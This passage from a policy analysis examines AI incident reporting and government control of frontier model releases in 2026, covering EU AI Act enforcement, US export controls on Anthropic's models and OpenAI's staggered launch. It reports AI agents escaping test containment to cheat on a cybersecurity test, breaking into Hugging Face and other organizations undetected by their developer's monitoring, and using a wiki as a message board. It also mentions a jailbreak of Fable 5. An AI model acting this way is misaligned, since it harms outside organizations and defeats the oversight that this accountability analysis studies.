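Any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, so a bill introduced in the next Congress would have to displace duties that companies have already begun to follow. People who favor public reports could accept preemption if the federal law kept the published frameworks and extended the Illinois audit requirement nationwide. They would lose most from a law that overrode the states and had developers report only to a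 federal agency in confidence.

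## What the reports have brought to light

Developers mostly report to officials in confidence, so outsiders can rarely compare a report with what happened. They had a chance in the summer of 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems and one of the victims published its own account.

### The break-ins

Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement about the intrusion but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of the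 infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's live service. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and took no customer data, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem. One of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

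OpenAI's public explanation was short at first. On July 24, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that others in the industry wanted to know how the break-in had happened. Five days later, Fortune contrasted OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, though he did not accuse it of malice.

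At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, two OpenAI employees spent forty minutes reconstructing the incident, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. A victim, some competitors and the press had therefore obtained a fairly detailed explanation in about two weeks, though they had no legal power to demand one.

They could do this only because Hugging Face had noticed the attack. According to Küsters, OpenAI's own monitoring system failed to detect what its agents were doing. This weakens any reporting duty, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice also start only once a company suspects its model, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time.

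### What the companies told the AI Office

OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The date of OpenAI's report is not public. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a European Commission official as telling reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI did so by July 21.

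To check whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for serious breaches, an outsider would need to know when the company first suspected its own models and when the report arrived.

The official's remark suggests that Anthropic told the Commission about its incident, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the company filed a formal report. The Commission has published a template for formal reports and has made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That removes one reason to stay silent, although officials can still use what they learn.

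The Commission first responded by holding talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Senior officials said on July 31 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A day later, ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) carried a Reuters story about the talks. Both incidents happened before the Commission could fine developers, so the companies may argue about the timing if it ever tries to punish them.

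### The first formal questions

According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first formal information requests, dated August 24, were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models and the buildings that house them to prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model. They also had to say how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle external safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

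Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said the security questions had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German news site, similarly reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking informally with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The two companies whose agents had just broken into other organizations may have avoided formal questions in August because they were already cooperating.

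A misleading answer in informal talks does not carry the same fine, and the AI Office eventually decided it needed a formal request. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily but that the Office judged the documents insufficient. On October 9, 80 days after OpenAI said its models were responsible, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission was demanding information from both companies.

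The Office asked the two companies how they test and contain their models. It also asked for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any EU-based organization (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and received answers. Four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not publicly found that either company broke the law, and it had issued no orders or fines.

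That pace is normal for the Commission but slow compared with AI development. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. By September 10, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Cornelißen. By the time the Commission finishes judging how OpenAI contained one generation of models, the company may have released several more. ENISA's tests partly make up for this by letting European officials examine newer models without relying on the companies' reports.

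### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, because OpenAI was running an internal test of an unreleased model. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

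His conclusion depends on the model being unreleased, but the break-in involved two models, and only one of them was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the trade group European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. An exemption for testing before release would be hard to apply to a product that customers could already use. The unreleased model was more capable, and the companies' lawyers could argue at length about which of the two did the damage.

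In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, but they warn that the law may not cover future ones. The most obvious example would be an incident involving only unreleased models.

Another argument relies on the fact that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world (MLex, 2026). A model that has broken into another company's systems is certainly affecting the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. This is sensible policy, but it is less certain that the text supports it. Testing in the real world seems to mean trials that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its model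 to get out.

The Commission suggested a broader argument to MLex, that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, which has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, makes a related argument that the exemption covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. The exemption would then not cover a model that a company's staff use every day. The argument is weaker for a model that was only undergoing a cybersecurity test, because the developer could say that it had not yet deployed the model anywhere.

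Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If internal use counts, a developer's duties under the Act could begin months before a launch. Otherwise, the developer could use its most capable model to build the next one, and the AI Office might never learn of an accident along the way.

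Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents one by one "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and says the Act will need updating if the exemption is that broad. People who worry about official discretion have good reason to agree, because a developer can't currently tell whether it must report an accident in its own laboratory, and the officials who will decide may also fine it for getting the answer wrong.

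*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI filed. The filing does not settle the question either, because OpenAI may have accepted that the duty applied or reported as a precaution.

The Commission may also be able to bring a case that does not depend on the reporting duty. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The companies could still invoke the exemption for research and testing.

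### What outsiders found

On September 11, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

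OpenAI may have had nothing to report if it is right. The Act does not say clearly how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the Act fairly narrowly. But if the researchers are right, four months passed before anyone outside OpenAI could question the company about an attack on another organization.

Published accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident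 for weeks before confirming it. A public list giving only the company, the date and a one-line subject for each incident report would settle the question without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The publicity had some effect. A Commission spokesman warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster, according to Euractiv. These steps were a real improvement, though they came after outsiders had made the RubyGems case public.

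Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Employees are better placed than security researchers to notice an incident that their company has decided not to report.

Officials have found it easier to enforce a duty that anyone can check. Euractiv had reported that many developers had published only a sketchy version of the required training-data summary, or none at all. In August the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. Journalists, copyright holders and officials can all see when a public document is missing, but only someone who already knows about an incident can tell that a report of it is missing.

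### Anthropic's risk report

A missing document is easier to notice than a company's inaccurate description of its own progress. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a risk report that included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

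A company could understate how much AI speeds up its research without meaning to, because there is no agreed way to measure the effect and its staff can easily misjudge a trend while they are in the middle of it. Still, Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so a low estimate can delay the point at which the company has to say it has crossed that threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen in current ones, so it did not accept METR's figure as the reason.

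Readers of Anthropic's report alone could not have found the problem, because the evidence was inside the company. METR's readers cannot fully check its conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions, but they know that an expert organization with access disagrees with the company, and in which direction. No reader of a confidential government report has learned anything comparable.

This case also shows that checking whether a company kept its promises takes test records, internal messages and interviews with staff. Comparing companies' published promises, as Stelling and colleagues did, is not enough.

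### Explanation, questioning, judgement and consequence

The table applies the four parts of Bovens's definition of accountability to each case as it stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Explanation | Questioning | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | To the AI Office and in public | Formal since October | Pending | No penalty so far |
| Anthropic and three organizations | To the Commission and in public; formal report unconfirmed | Formal since October | Pending | No penalty so far |
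| OpenAI and RubyGems | No formal report; public reply after researchers' disclosure | Informal contact | None published | No penalty known |
| Training-data summaries | Sketchy or missing at many companies | Formal since August | None published | Fines possible |
| Anthropic's risk report | In the report | By METR | Published, with redactions | No legal penalty |
| 2024 US survey | In confidence | By questionnaire | None published | None known |

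The American survey provides the weakest evidence that reporting makes developers answerable. Officials may have questioned a company closely in private, and the answers may have informed later policy, but nobody outside government can confirm either possibility.

The European record is better, since officials noticed that voluntary answers were inadequate and moved to formal questions backed by fines. For Bovens, a possible sanction is enough, but the Commission can impose one only if the Act covers what the companies did. If Küsters is right about testing, OpenAI volunteered its report on Hugging Face, and the Commission had no power to punish the company for a poor one.

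METR, by contrast, had the access and expertise to reach a judgement but no power to penalize Anthropic. The Commission can impose penalties and may demand similar access, but its small staff will have to show that they can use that access. If the Commission settles the two cases without publishing a decision, other developers will still not know whether they have to report a model that escapes from a test.

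## Whether reporting leads to control over release

European officials may have too little power over a model that escapes from a test, but critics of reporting worry that officials who learn about a model early will start deciding whether it can be released. In less than four weeks in June 2026, the United States government said it had no intention of licensing AI models, took two of them off the market, and persuaded a company to offer a third only to customers whose names officials had seen.

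The 2023 order was a plain reporting duty that lasted almost 15 months, and there is no public record of officials using it to hold back a release. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit a launch in June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. If that is right, officials made no such request under the 2023 order.

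The government collected reports for about a year without visibly controlling releases, but this is limited evidence that reporting doesn't lead to control. Nobody knows what the same officials would have done with a report that frightened them. Because the order's threshold was so high, they probably saw few finished models that they might have wanted to stop, and a private request for a delay might never have become public. Models in 2024 were also much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that alarmed officials two years later.

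### The order that Trump first declined to sign

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organizations for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. On April 30, the Trump administration blocked an expansion of the program, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Officials were therefore influencing who could use a frontier model before they had a formal system for reviewing one.

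The White House then drafted an order to create such a system. Gizmodo published the text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft let developers voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington.

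David Sacks had called the president to relay a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, slow American companies and help China. The draft already disclaimed any such requirement, in the same words as the final order, but this did not satisfy him.

The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein agreed with him that a voluntary program could become the template for a compulsory one, and that a secret benchmark would let officials favor some companies over others. But they still thought the country was worse off without the order. They argued that the government would get access to models anyway, through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. After a serious incident, a White House with no settled process would improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". They published this on May 26, 17 days before the government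 took Anthropic's models offline.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. It cut the early access period from 90 days to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The change may help developers less than it appears to, because the 30 days run until the developer shares the model with trusted partners, not until public release. Suppose a company gives a model to officials on September 1, to hospitals and banks on October 1, and to the public on November 1. Officials would have had access for two months before the public did. The order has no rule for what happens if officials want more time.

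Under the order as published in the Federal Register, nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement. Defense One described this as a ban on licensing by agencies, but the clause is narrower. It leaves open whether another law authorizes licensing, and a separate clause preserves the authority that agencies already have. A developer reading the order on June 2 could conclude that it gave officials no new power to stop a release, but could not rule out that they already had that power.

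Early access was also less new to companies than Sacks feared. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examine their models before release. The order mainly extended this practice to more agencies, including the National Security Agency. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told clients that developers would keep control of their launch dates but the voluntary terms might well spread into government purchasing standards and contracts.

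### June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. In the weeks before the launch, the US government had joined Anthropic and outside testers in trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

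The warning that led to the shutdown came from another company, Amazon. On June 11, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that someone could jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials then held an emergency meeting.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next day, Friday, June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says in the same article that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Politico reported that officials had allowed 24 hours.

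According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another reconstruction in Fortune (2026) partly reconciles these accounts. It says that after the ultimatum, Anthropic argued in a series of calls that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. If so, the company knew roughly what the complaint was by the afternoon and thought it too minor to justify withdrawing a product. Officials could easily have taken that position as a refusal.

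Axios' *Scoop*, the first report on the order, cites an official as saying that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official probably meant withdrawing Fable rather than delaying its launch, because the model had been on sale for two days when Jassy called and the other accounts describe a request to take it down.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

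### The legal instrument

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The same Bureau sent out the 2024 AI survey. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

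The legal basis did not fit the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The essay argues that using a model probably does not count as exporting it, because the user receives answers but never the weights or the source code. Commerce might reply that a rival who collects enough answers can train a copy, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay answers that export rules do not treat the release of compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

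These doubts did not delay the order's effect. Anthropic complied within hours, and no legal remedy could have kept the models running that weekend.

### The stated reasons

Officials gave reasons for the order besides the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that an organization had gained access to Mythos and might pass it to China. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better filter, but a filter would not secure the government's computers or identify a Chinese user of Mythos. The company could not tell what would satisfy officials without knowing which concern mattered most.

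Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

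Kahn also relayed the view that Anthropic had brought this on itself by telling everyone how dangerous Mythos was. That view is troubling for honest reporting, because if officials treat a company's own warning as grounds for restricting its product, the next company has a good reason to describe its model's dangers more mildly.

The technical case against Fable looks weak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

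Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but Katie Moussouris, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, also concluded that the finding should never have triggered an export control. Moussouris runs a security company and believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. Officials may have had other evidence, such as the basis for the worry about China, but they did not put it in the letter.

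In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

### How the models came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick loosened the controls in two steps. On June 26 he first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to organizations that officials had approved by name. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios'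 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts their duration at 18 days. Fable became publicly available again on July 1.

Anthropic changed its product and its dealings with the government in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, at the price of wrongly blocking more ordinary programming requests. It also made four commitments:

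- to give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them;
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- to work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

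Anthropic presented these as an expansion of nearly two years of cooperation, and some might have come anyway. But Lutnick's June 26 letter, which loosened the controls, also recorded the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Bove adds that the risk of officials switching off Anthropic's models again could have hindered its planned share sale.

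Critics argue that reporting requirements lead to government control over the release of models. In Anthropic's case, the government used its control first, and the company then promised to share more information with it.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, fits much better with the theory that reporting leads to control over release. OpenAI showed the White House what the model could do before launching it. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to limit the release. A source told Axios that the offices asked for this because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

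On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose participation the company had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI described the process more mildly, as sending in names and receiving feedback.

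CAISI tested the model over the following days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided the timing. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9.

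The official was probably right about the law, since the June order did not require OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, after Anthropic turned down a request. OpenAI said it had accepted the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It evidently expected that refusing would delay the release longer than agreeing. In practice, OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, which is most of what a license would have required.

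The restriction lasted 13 days and did not cover all users. A supporter of early access could call it a success, because officials examined a powerful model, selected users had it in the meantime, and the public waited less than two weeks. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan objected to the lack of rules more than to the delay. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". An ordinary license comes with published criteria and usually a way to appeal, but a company that was not among OpenAI's 20 selected customers had neither.

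### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until August 1 to replace these improvised arrangements with a voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported that only companies taking part would see the details. The order requires secrecy for the tests that decide which models count as covered, but not for the framework, so the White House chose not to publish it.

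Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. Developers are to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access for the developer's employees.

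If the reports are accurate, that last condition goes beyond release, because a company could have to restrict its own use of a new model for up to 30 days while officials examine it. People who worry about what developers do with unreleased models may welcome this. But officials would be asking a lot of companies that are formally free to decline, and doing so in a document the public cannot read.

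The framework appears to exempt open-weight models. The exemption might help some smaller developers, who would face fewer hurdles than the leading companies. Others told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Companies that publish their weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exemption also leaves a security gap, because it seems to cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

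Adam Thierer, who had criticized Biden's reporting requirement before Congress in 2024, told Nolan that the new arrangement looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome". His comparison is plausible, because only companies that officials invite can learn the framework's terms.

Very little is known about how officials have used the framework since August. There is no public list of the models companies have submitted, how long the reviews took, or any delays officials requested. No second order like the one of June 12 has become public. The framework may have made such orders unnecessary, or companies may now settle objections in private, and outsiders could not tell which.

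### The cryptography request

In December 2026 officials reportedly tried to influence research as well as releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and state secrets. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

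The companies responded on December 5 with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but the statement did not announce a pause.

In this case, a disclosure led to a request for restraint. The agency could hardly have made such a precise request if the companies had kept quiet. It also had a serious reason, because a published method for breaking a widely used code could expose old secrets before anyone replaced the code. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will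 stay in one country or a few companies.

The companies had not publicly agreed to the pause by December 5, so the request had not amounted to an order, at least by then. But they may find it hard to treat even a request as optional when the director of the agency making it decides which of their models the June order covers.

### Registration as permission in China

China shows how a duty to register can work as a license. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose public AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to accept their filing before they open a chatbot to the public, although the earlier algorithm rules, which the measures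 incorporate, allow filing up to ten working days after launch. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, once it had approval. The regulator can hold up a release by not accepting the filing, and it judges political content as well as safety, since the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". The system does not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public.

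### What officials needed to stop a model

| Case | How officials learned of the danger | What they used | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Compulsory reports | Nothing known | No known delay |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Warning from Amazon | Export controls | Offline for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's preview | Request | Limited release for 13 days |
| Cryptography research | Companies' disclosures | Request | No pause announced |

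Events in the United States do not fit the simplest version of the critics' fear, that a reporting duty grows into a licensing system. Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025. The government took Anthropic's models offline almost 17 months later, when no federal law required developers to report on their models. Officials acted on a warning from a private company and used a law that Congress had passed in 2018 for other purposes. Even if Anthropic had never shared anything with the government, Jassy could have called the White House and Lutnick could have sent his letter.

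Early access also did not automatically lead officials to intervene. The government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and no public account describes an objection at that stage.

GPT-5.6 is the main objection that supporters of reporting have to answer. Officials face public scrutiny when they withdraw a product already in use. Anthropic's customers complained, newspapers covered the outage for weeks, and members of Congress asked for the evidence. Holding back a model that nobody outside the company has used attracts far less attention, because no customer loses access to it. Early access therefore makes it easier for officials to intervene, even though it gives them no new legal power. It can also make intervention less disruptive, and a developer might reasonably prefer a staggered launch to a sudden shutdown.

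Whether companies shared information voluntarily or under a legal requirement mattered less than either side expected. No known restriction followed the mandatory reporting under the 2023 order, but restrictions followed within weeks when companies voluntarily shared their models in 2026. By then, the models had become much better at cyberattacks, and the administration had shown that it would use export controls against a company that said no. There are too few cases to tell how much each change contributed.

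The June events support Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning that officials without a settled process would improvise. Trump had signed the order by June 12, but the framework did not yet exist, so officials had no agreed test for how serious a jailbreak had to be and no agreed deadline for a company to respond. A public framework could have supplied both. The framework that officials finished in August may do so, but developers that have not seen it cannot rely on it.

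On the night in June when the American government stopped its Fable model, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European Commission already has a statutory power to withdraw a model but has not yet used it. The American government had no such power and stopped two models using its export-control power, which it has not given up.

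## What law and courts do to limit officials

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, before any court ruled on them. No court ruled on the 2023 reporting duty either, although it lasted almost 15 months and critics had argued from the start that the president had no authority to impose it.

### Could the president demand the reports?

The dispute is about one section of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4555(a). It lets the president, "in his discretion", obtain information and require reports from "any person" as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

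The government's case relies first on the breadth of these words. An AI developer is a person in the legal sense, and the section lets the president decide what information he needs. The government doesn't have to show a shortage before it studies an industry, since the study is how it would find one. The government then links AI to defense through the Act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, whether "physical or cyber-based". A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software bears on both, as does the model's security against theft by foreign spies.

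Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, accepts that this wording is broad and that Biden plausibly relied on it. But she reads "in his discretion" together with the words that follow. On her reading, the president may decide what he needs to administer the Act, which exists to ensure the country has essential goods for its defense. Eisenhower used it to expand mining, and Trump used it to get ventilators made during the pandemic. She points out that AI is not in short supply. In her view, the 2023 reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation, which is not a purpose of the Act.

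She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, judges hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute clearly grants it.

Mehra overstates the mismatch between the order and the Act. The aims she quotes, such as reducing discrimination and protecting workers, come from the order's opening sections. The reporting section's own stated purpose is to keep safe and reliable AI available, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". The major questions doctrine also applies poorly to reports from at most 15 companies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the case she cites, the agency claimed a power that could have changed how the whole country generates electricity.

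Her argument works better against the permanent rule that Commerce proposed than against the 2024 survey. A study normally ends, but the rule would require quarterly reports on safety and reliability in general, with no end date, which looks more like supervision.

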